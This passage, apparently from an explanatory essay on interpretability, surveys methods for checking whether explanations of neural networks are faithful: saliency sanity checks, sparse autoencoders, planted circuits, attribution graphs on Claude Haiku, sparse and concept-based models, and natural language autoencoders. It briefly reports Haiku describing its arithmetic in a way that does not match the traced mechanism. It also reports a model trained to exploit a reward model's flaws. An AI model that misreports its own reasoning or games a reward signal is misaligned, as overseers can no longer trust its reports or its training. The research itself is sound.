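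Later work has qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradient calculation unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task. It used images containing both a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop passed on these images, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the maps of a random network. The task probably matters because a picture of a single object leaves a method little else to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything.

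This suggests that a method can fail on one task and be useful on another, as Jacovi and Goldberg expected of faithfulness in general. The maps in the original experiment were still uninformative about the network they were meant to explain. Passing the test is only weak evidence of faithfulness, because a map that changes when the weights change must depend on the weights but could depend on them in a misleading way.

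### Planting a rule or a set of features

The images with two objects can also be used to test explanation maps, because the researchers decided which object determined the label and so knew roughly where a correct map should point. But their rule governs the data, and the network may have learned something else, such as a difference in size that happens to go with shape. A map that highlighted the whole shape would look right whether the network used shape or size.

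Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the internal quantities a method is meant to find. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a long list of *features*. Its users hope each feature will match a concept people recognise. The list is long because a network may represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers, by letting their representations overlap.

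Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations of 100 numbers each. Every activation was the sum of about 20 features from a fixed list of 3,200. They then trained four leading types of sparse autoencoder on these activations and gave each one the correct numbers of total and active features, which nobody knows for a real network.

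In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of their variation. But three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the planted features, almost all of which were the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, the best type recovered 99.9%, while another found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200.

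An autoencoder can therefore copy a network's activations reasonably well using the wrong parts, much as a rule about job changes could copy the lender's decisions. The percentages may not carry over to language models, because Korznikov and colleagues drew their features at random and switched each one on independently, whereas concepts in real text tend to occur together.

### Networks with a known circuit

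The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to write it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) translates short, readable code into the parameters of a *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers contain *attention* layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and other layers that process each position separately.

One of their examples calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network first marks every position that holds an "x" with a 1 and every other position with a 0. An attention layer then averages these marks over the positions up to and including the current one. Each position has 14 numbers, of which 12 describe the input, one is the mark and one is the fraction. Anyone can check a proposed explanation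 of this network against the code.

Compiled networks are much neater than trained ones. Most of their parameters are zero, and each quantity has its own place. Lindner and colleagues compressed some of them into fewer dimensions, which forced less important quantities to overlap but left the many zeros in the rest of the structure. This neatness makes the test easy. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a method that perfectly identified the right attention components in four compiled networks, but in a network that does only one thing, nearly any active part will belong to the circuit.

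Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, tried to get closer to real networks by training each network to contain a planned circuit instead of writing the circuit directly. Besides training on ordinary examples, they took an activation from one part of the network while it processed one input and inserted it while the network processed another. If that part was meant to carry out a step of the program, the output had to change exactly as it would if someone changed the same step in the program. If the part lay outside the planned circuit, the output had to stay the same. Without this last requirement, parts outside the circuit influenced the answers even though the network performed perfectly.

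The collection has 86 networks, and the researchers used 16 of them to compare five methods of finding circuits. The two best methods were one that deletes a component whenever this has little effect and one that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients taken at several points. A version of the second method that takes the gradient at only one point did poorly. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits worked out by hand, had not clearly shown that the deletion method was better than one of the weaker methods.

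Even in these networks, the true mechanism is not completely certain. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of replacing them with activations from another input, some parts outside the planned circuits did affect the output. They concede that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though researchers widely regard setting activations to zero as an unreliable test. The trained networks also had unusually small gradients, possibly because they were trained for a long time to match the program exactly. This may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they would not have in ordinary networks.

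### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested explanation methods on natural circuits in four language models and on a planted circuit in one other network. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary".

For the planted circuit, the researchers could check which connections each method ranked highest. A score of 1 means that every connection in the circuit ranks above every connection outside it, and random rankings should score about 0.5. For natural models, they had to judge circuits by their outputs. They kept circuits of various sizes, replaced the activity in the rest of the network, and measured how far the result departed from the whole model's behaviour. The best score on this measure is 0.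 The table gives both results for the sentence task. The natural model is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 outputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Testing each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating effects from one gradient | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Estimating effects from several gradients, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
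| Following similarities between parts, without interventions | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Testing every connection separately gave the circuits that best matched GPT-2's outputs, but it did worse than a random ranking on the planted circuit. Following similarities recovered the planted circuit quite well but matched GPT-2 badly. The two sets of results come from different networks, and there was only one planted circuit, so some of this may be chance. The researchers also used fewer examples for the separate tests because those tests are slow. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that a method whose circuits match a model's outputs has found the parts the model uses.

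The benchmark's other half tests how well methods locate individual steps of a procedure. To add 17 and 25, a person adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, and gets 42. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry. If a researcher has correctly located the carried 1 in a language model, replacing it with the corresponding part of the activation from 30 + 47 should make the model answer 32. The best method produced this kind of change 65% of the time in one model, and results in another were no better than chance. Across the tasks, features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the individual numbers in the activations.

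Mueller and colleagues point out that these models may not have a "carry" step. A low score could therefore mean either that the method failed or that the hypothesis was wrong, whereas with a planted circuit it means that the method failed.

Other teams have since improved on the benchmark's results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that teams got better at finding circuits by combining several methods and discarding connections with unstable effects. They got better at finding individual steps by reading activations in more flexible, nonlinear ways. The second improvement is harder to interpret, because a flexible enough method can appear to find a step that the network does not carry out.

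### Untrained networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time reported regions of its brain that responded to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and proposes untrained networks as the equivalent of the salmon. If a method finds a mechanism in an untrained network, which has random weights, finding the same mechanism in a trained network proves little.

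The paper applies this idea to *probes*, simple models trained to read some property of the text from a network's activations. A successful probe is often taken to show that the network represents the property. Researchers trained probes to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones using the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, and then did the same with 100 randomised copies. They calculated

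p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ 101

If no random copy does as well as the trained network, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random copies at any of them.

Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a probe can still detect a word like "dreadful". Its accuracy shows that the information is present, not that the network has done anything with it. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. A third experiment showed a clearer effect of training. Probes could partly recover the latitude and longitude of places from the names alone, before any layer had processed them, but by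 the last layers they did clearly better on a trained network than on its random counterparts. The control therefore separates what training added from what was already in the words.

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

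In a trained model, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, whereas in random models most features still responded to only one or a few. "Active on the word 'the'" may be an accurate description of a feature in a random network. Heap and colleagues accept that such a network still performs a simple computation, which an autoencoder might describe faithfully. An accurate description of a feature is therefore not evidence that the model learned it.

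Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison by keeping part of the autoencoder random instead of the language model. These versions scored 0.87 for the quality of their descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to what the language model knew. The rest of each autoencoder still learned, however. In one version, the features could also move away from their random starting directions if they kept a similarity of at least 0.8 (where 1 means identical), which allows a substantial learned component of up to 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The result still shows that the usual scores barely depend on whether an autoencoder was free to find the right features.

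### The dispute over attention weights

For each position in a text, an attention layer gives every position it can draw on a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. These attention weights seem to need no separate explanation method, because they are part of the model's own calculation, anyone with access can read them, and a heat map of them appears to show which words are important.

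In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace questioned whether attention weights explain a network's output. They studied fairly small networks that classified texts and answered questions. The attention weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when a word was removed. Shuffling the weights, or substituting very different ones found by search, often left the output almost unchanged. They argued that a heat map of the original weights cannot show why the network gave an answer if quite different weights would have led to the same one.

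For example, suppose that two positions in a film review each supply a value of −2 towards the verdict. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the result is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−2) = −2, and swapping the weights doesn't change it. Two positions can easily supply similar values, because earlier layers have mixed information from the surrounding words into each of them. For the same reason, a large weight on the position of "dreadful" is not necessarily a large weight on the word itself.

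Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text while leaving the rest of the network alone, so no model would produce the alternative weights. As a fairer test, they trained whole networks to give the same answers with different attention. Such networks existed, but on some tasks very different weights were harder to obtain than the earlier results had suggested. When they transferred both sets of weights to a simpler model that looked at each word separately, the original weights were more useful than the alternatives, so they did contain information about which words mattered.

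They also found that on some tasks a network did nearly as well with equal attention weights everywhere. They said those tasks could not show whether attention explains anything, because the network hardly needed it. The objection to the experiment is fair, but it does not help someone looking at a heat map from such a network, because the map would look as meaningful as any other.

The two sides also wanted different things from an explanation. Jain and Wallace looked for the one set of weights responsible for an answer, while Wiegreffe and Pinter held that an explanation can be good without being the only one. Neither position justifies treating a heat map as a direct record of a model's reasons. Lee and colleagues take up an argument that attention heat maps often help researchers form ideas without giving them a claim that a test could prove wrong.

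In the compiled network that counts the letter "x", the attention layer gives each of the four letters in "xacx" a weight of 1/4 at the end of the string. These weights are correct, because each letter counts equally towards the fraction of letters that are "x". But a network that counted the letter "a" would have exactly the same weights. They show where the layer gets its information, not which letter the network counts. The previous layer determines that by marking which letters are "x".

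### Small and tidy mechanisms

Gupta and colleagues describe their collection as a worst case for explanation methods, meaning that a method that cannot find the circuit in these small networks will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. That is a reasonable presumption, but small gradients may have made some methods fail for reasons peculiar to the planted networks. Success on these networks is even harder to extend to language models, because each network carries out one short program, while a language model does a vast number of things with the same parameters. The researchers did not test sparse autoencoders on their collection because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much.

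Planting a circuit also removes the problem, seen in the XOR experiment, of several circuits that can each produce the answer. Training penalises a second route because, if one existed, changing the planned circuit would not change the output as the program predicts. Natural networks often have more than one route. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites cases where a network's behaviour continued after researchers disabled a component, because other parts compensated. A method could score perfectly on every planted circuit and still, in a real language model, report one of several working routes as the only one.

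## Tracing the mechanism inside language models

No one designs the circuits in an ordinary language model, so researchers have to infer how it reaches an answer from its parameters and activations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, can read every parameter and record every activation, yet it writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the strategies its models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Such a model is completely inspectable to its developer but has very little interpretability.

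Researchers can try to find out what each number inside a network represents. They take one *neuron*, a unit that produces one of these numbers, collect the texts that make it most active, and look for what those texts have in common. In language models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network lets its representations of concepts overlap so that it can hold more concepts than it has numbers. For example, a network could give each of three concepts its own pattern in an activation of only two numbers:

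| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rhyme | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Quotation mark | −0.5 | −0.87 |

If the first number is −0.5, the text could involve either a rhyme or a quotation mark, so the first number has no single meaning. The network can still detect each concept by multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adding the products. When only Texas is present, the sums are 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the others. A function that turns negative numbers into zero then leaves 1, 0 and 0, which correctly marks only Texas as present.

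If Texas and a rhyme are both present, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the reading for each weakens to 0.5. If all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel out and the network loses all three. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. This is usually the case in text, since most sentences involve neither Texas nor a rhyme.

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that recovered so few of the planted features in the previous section, is designed to undo this overlap by rebuilding each activation from a few features. Its training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and having many features active at once. It should find the three patterns in the table if trained on enough activations from the example above.

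Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that training rewards only the accuracy of the rebuilt activation, so it doesn't require the features to be readable. Names are usually tested by whether they predict when the feature will be active, but a name can also pass this test by describing something that tends to accompany what the feature responds to.

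It is also unclear how much researchers need these tools. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that ordinary neurons work about as well as autoencoder features for describing circuits with few parts. If so, the difficulty of interpreting individual neurons is a weaker reason to replace them than many researchers had assumed.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

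A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains, but a circuit also has to show how one activation leads to the next. This is difficult to trace through *MLP layers*, which process each position in the text separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that a readable feature usually combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, and following all of them can make the circuit too large to study. They instead used a *transcoder*, a small network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using only a few active features, so it can replace the layer.

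Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this idea so that a feature at one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLP layers. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the transcoder to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLP layers.
2. Put it in place of those layers and keep the original attention layers. The result is the *replacement model*.
3. Choose one prompt, meaning a piece of text for the model to continue. Copy the attention weights from the original model's run on that prompt, and add whatever corrections are needed to make every layer's output exactly right.
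4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. These contributions form an *attribution graph*.
5. Remove the parts of the graph that contribute little, then group similar features by hand.

They applied the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku.

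After step 2, the replacement for the research model chose the same next piece of text as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Haiku was harder to copy. Its transcoder's error in reproducing the MLP outputs averaged 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

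The outputs match perfectly after step 3, but this is no evidence that the mechanism is right, because the corrections would produce a perfect match on that prompt even if the transcoder had learned a completely different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point and use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for whether the two models respond alike when researchers disturb them.

The contributions in step 4 are simple products:

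contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of the connection

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.4. It contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the "say Austin" feature. If a "capital city" feature adds 0.9 and the corrections add 0.1, the total is 2.2. The calculation is this simple only because step 3 holds the attention weights fixed. The corrections appear in the graph as *error nodes*, which affect other parts of the graph but are themselves unexplained.

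Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so step 5 cuts it down to a size that readers can follow. This typically removes nine out of ten nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph accounted for. For one prompt about the acronym of an invented organisation, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on a measure of completeness, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

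### The capital of the state containing Dallas

When given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". A person might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. A language model could do the same, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports two routes to "Austin" in the attribution graph. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to favour "Austin". The other was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

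The researchers then intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it continued with words that were not capitals. They also ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to identify the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

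The sentence still mentioned only Dallas, so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. Something inside Haiku represents the state, and the answer depends on it. But the experiment does not show how much the two-step route usually contributes compared with the direct one. To change the model's output, researchers often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its original value instead of switching it off. They suspect the features capture only part of the mechanism. Such large changes can also put the model into states that ordinary text would never produce, where the two routes may contribute in different proportions than usual.

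### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku's addition of 36 and 59 can be used to compare a traced computation with the model's own account of it. In the attribution graph, one path approximated the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. A separate path worked out the last digit, with a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 leading to one for sums ending in 5. Haiku answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

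When the researchers asked how it got 95, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in schools. It is easy to follow and gives the right answer for any two numbers, so someone could use it to predict every answer Haiku gets right. But the graph showed no such sequence of steps, even when the researchers traced the answer in the conversation that contained the explanation. Haiku's explanation is therefore interpretable and, wherever Haiku adds correctly, behaviourally faithful, but apparently not mechanistically faithful. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process.

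Some of the interventions support this conclusion better than others. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. But the school method would also give 98 if the 6 became a 9 (39 + 59 = 98), so this result does not distinguish the two methods. Suppressing the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was a more useful test. The answers then spread over a range of about 5, as one would expect if a separate path was still estimating the answer's size, a step the school method does not have. Suppressing the features for approximate size did not affect the last-digit path.

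The graph was less accurate at predicting exact answers. Suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92 by the same reasoning as before, since 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91.

Addition also let researchers check the names of features, because they could run all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found many mistakes in the names they had given features based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they had named one feature as if it were active for any sum ending in 5, but it was active for adding a 6 and a 9 and not for 7 + 8. Researchers can't run every possible sentence about Texas or every possible harmful request, so the names of features for such topics probably contain mistakes they have not caught.

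The same feature, for adding a 6 and a 9, was also active outside arithmetic problems, when Haiku had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than further tests on the original sum would be.

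### Whether the graph describes the original model

The researchers selected these cases from their successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their published examples a biased sample.

Many of the failures involve attention. When the researchers asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature that marks the correct option, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The method copies the attention weights from the original run, so a graph can show what information the attention layers moved but not why they moved it. For other prompts, error nodes take up most of the graph. In one such case, a request for malicious software disguised by scrambled spelling, the researchers could not trace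 what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

Even a clear graph primarily explains the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld compare this to research on laboratory animals, where biologists study a convenient organism to draw conclusions about another. The graph explains the original model only if the replacement is faithful to it. Matching outputs cannot establish faithfulness, since different mechanisms can agree on every output, as the two methods for XOR do.

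Ameisen and colleagues give an example of how the mechanisms could differ. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their method showed a short path from Copenhagen to Denmark. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer, they saw a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthened each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph is easier to follow partly because it misdescribes the computation.

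The best reply to the objection is that the researchers intervene in the original model and observe its output. Haiku, not the replacement, answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept that a replacement with the wrong mechanism would tend to predict effects that do not appear. They think these interventions reduce the problem but do not remove it, because the features that researchers manipulate still come from the transcoder.

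The reply applies more to outputs than to internal effects. During an intervention, the researchers hold the outputs of the MLP layers fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on other features before that layer are certain to agree with the graph, whatever the original model would have done. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. They also had some freedom in choosing the layer, since they usually tried several and used the one with the largest effect.

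Ameisen and colleagues also ran two broader tests that did not depend on selected examples. Across 20 prompts, they suppressed every feature in each graph and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly. They also disturbed the research model and its corrected replacement in the same way. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but they diverged considerably over the following layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

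Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has since published replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

### Language models with very few connections

Researchers would not need a replacement if the language model itself were readable, as Rudin recommends for smaller models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to build such a model at OpenAI by removing most of its connections. A neuron with few connections is less able to take part in many unrelated computations. After each training step, they kept the largest weights (the parameters that connect parts of the network) and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

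They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit that does this is small enough to describe completely:

- In an early layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
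- A later attention layer uses the response of the first neuron to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's number to the position where the text ends.
- A positive number produces a double mark, and a negative number produces a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It performed the task almost perfectly when the researchers froze the rest of the model at its average activity. In general, when they removed only the circuits, performance on the tasks collapsed. Across all the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

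Gao and colleagues used a circuit for matching brackets to predict a failure they had not known about. In Python, square brackets enclose a list, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The sparse model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If, for example, it treated any average above 0.15 as a nested list, two opening brackets among 10 pieces of text would give 0.2, which is correct, but two among 40 would give 0.05, and the model would treat the list as not nested. The researchers tested the complete model and found that it did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This successful prediction is much more convincing evidence for the explanation than its fit to the cases it came from.

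Each circuit still took a researcher about a day of work, and the team chose the three it studied in detail partly because they looked simple. Understanding how a circuit performs one task also doesn't explain everything its parts do. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the task uses only nine of them, and some of the nodes respond to other things in ordinary code. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted.

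*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests weights one at a time instead of starting from a task. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is encouraging because the method does not depend on researchers thinking of the right task.

Size is the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues struggled to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most advanced systems. Making the models larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but at a given size, removing more connections made the model worse at predicting text.

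To get around this, they also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with small networks that translate between the activations of the two. They call the results preliminary. If this approach succeeds, the sparse model becomes another replacement model, and researchers will again have to show that it works the same way as the original.

### Language models with built-in concepts

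Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, took a different approach at the company Guide Labs. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, far more than the sparse models. Most of it is an ordinary dense network. Just before the output, however, the network has to express its activation in terms of named concepts, plus a remainder for anything the concepts do not cover. The score for each possible word is a sum:

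score = contributions of the concepts + remainder

Suppose "Texas" contributes 2 to the score for "Austin", "government" contributes 1.5 and the remainder is 0.5. The score is 4, and removing "Texas" would reduce it to 2. A reader can work this out without running the model again, because the model calculates the score by adding these numbers.

Madsen and colleagues define faithfulness by two conditions. *Agreement* requires the explanation to predict what happens when someone intervenes:

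|actual change in the score − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The number ξ is the largest error the user will accept. The error is zero for the concepts' contributions because the score is a simple sum.

*Validity* requires an intervention to be of a kind that the model encountered in training. Many attribution methods measure a word's importance by replacing it with zeros or a random word. An ordinary model may never have seen such a text, so its response might have more to do with the damage than with the missing word. Steerling learned by filling in words hidden behind a special mask symbol, so masking a word to measure its importance gives the model a familiar kind of input. Some of the interventions on Haiku are questionable by this standard, since they pushed features to levels that the model would not have reached in training.

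The two conditions concern the effects of changes, so an explanation can meet both and still be misleading. For example, a concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender. The explanation would then correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about why that effect occurs. Madsen and colleagues therefore also require, among other things, that the names be accurate and that the concepts account for a large enough share of the output. If most of the score came from the remainder, the concepts would explain very little of it, even though the sum was exact.

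The accuracy of the concept names depends on the training data. An automated system labelled more than a trillion pieces of text with some 33,000 concepts. A language model then checked samples of these labels, rating their relevance from 1 to 5. A rating of 2 counted as a success, so a concept had to be only minimally present in the text. This is a low standard for labels that readers will take as the reasons for an output.

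The explanation also covers only the end of the computation. The part of the model that handles concepts contains 4% of its parameters. Most of the rest determines which concepts become active, and the sum does not explain how. A user could learn that "Texas" raised the score for "Austin" but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas, the step that the attribution graph traced in Haiku. Madsen and colleagues say that they guarantee answers to specified questions and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

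The loss in performance appears to be modest. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the averages for open models of similar size, which had used between 2 and 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with the effect of less training, so the researchers also trained series of smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation. The concepts caused a small loss of efficiency that did not change with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder.

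If this continues in larger models, developers could partially explain every output with little extra computation. With the sparse models, researchers can explain every step, but only in a few small tasks. Neither approach comes close to fully explaining how a large language model produces an ordinary paragraph.

### What interventions leave out, and the work they take

An intervention that changes an answer shows that the answer depended on what the researchers changed, but not that this was the main cause. Lindsey and colleagues studied a language model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in a *reward model*, a system that scores responses during training. One of these flaws was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the language model answered "Chocolate".

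In the attribution graph, features representing the reward model's flaws contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the support came from general recipe features, apparently because training had made the model tend to suggest chocolate. Yet suppressing the features for the reward model's flaws changed the answer to "vegetables". A small contribution can determine the answer when two options have similar scores.

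Interventions are much better at confirming that a mechanism exists than at ruling one out, because researchers can test only the features they have found. Attribution graphs leave out inactive features, attention and whatever is inside the error nodes. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing dangerous in a model with their methods would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

Ruling things out would require many more graphs. An experienced researcher can usually understand a successful graph within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. At two hours per graph, a researcher working 2,000 hours a year could study 1,000 prompts. If a quarter of the graphs were informative, that would give 250 explanations a year, which is fewer than the number of questions a model may answer in a second.

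Larger models need larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 3,800 hours for a 9-billion-parameter model. The second model is 4.5 times as large, but training its transcoder would take about 18 times as long, partly because the estimate also assumes more features and more training text.

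A larger transcoder copies the original more closely but creates more work for people. Naming all 30 million features for Haiku, at one minute each, would take 57 years without a break, so researchers name only those that appear in the graphs they study. Ameisen and colleagues also found that features became less general as the transcoder grew. When they gave Haiku 12 different prompts that it completed with "during", they found no feature that was active on all of them. Someone who wants to describe how the model produces that word has to find the separate features and group them by hand.

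Researchers have begun to automate some of this work. One recent method, the natural language autoencoder, uses a language model to describe activations directly in English. This removes most of the labour, but the explanation is once again text written by a model.

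## Descriptions of internal states written by language models

Several methods use one language model to describe the activations of another, the *target model*, in ordinary English. Anyone can read such a description in a minute, whereas an experienced researcher may need an hour or two to understand an attribution graph. But the graph lists the features and contributions behind its account, while the description doesn't show how the describing model arrived at it.

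### How a natural language autoencoder works

Researchers at Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder* in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two copies of the target model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* reads only those passages and produces a list of numbers as its estimate of the activation. Training has five steps:

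1. Run the target model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network. The target model itself does not change.
2. Give both copies a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model reading them would be "thinking about". The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.
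3. Have the verbaliser write descriptions of new activations and the reconstructor turn each one back into numbers.
4. Calculate the squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the reconstructed ones.
5. Adjust the verbaliser to make descriptions with small errors more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors. Then return to step 3.

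If an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. To judge whether that is large, the researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance from the average activation)

If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.4 from their mean, an average error of 0.08 gives a score of 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The warm start typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. After full training, the autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. The score measures how closely two lists of numbers match, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the sentences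 are true.

### Why the training requires neither readable nor true text

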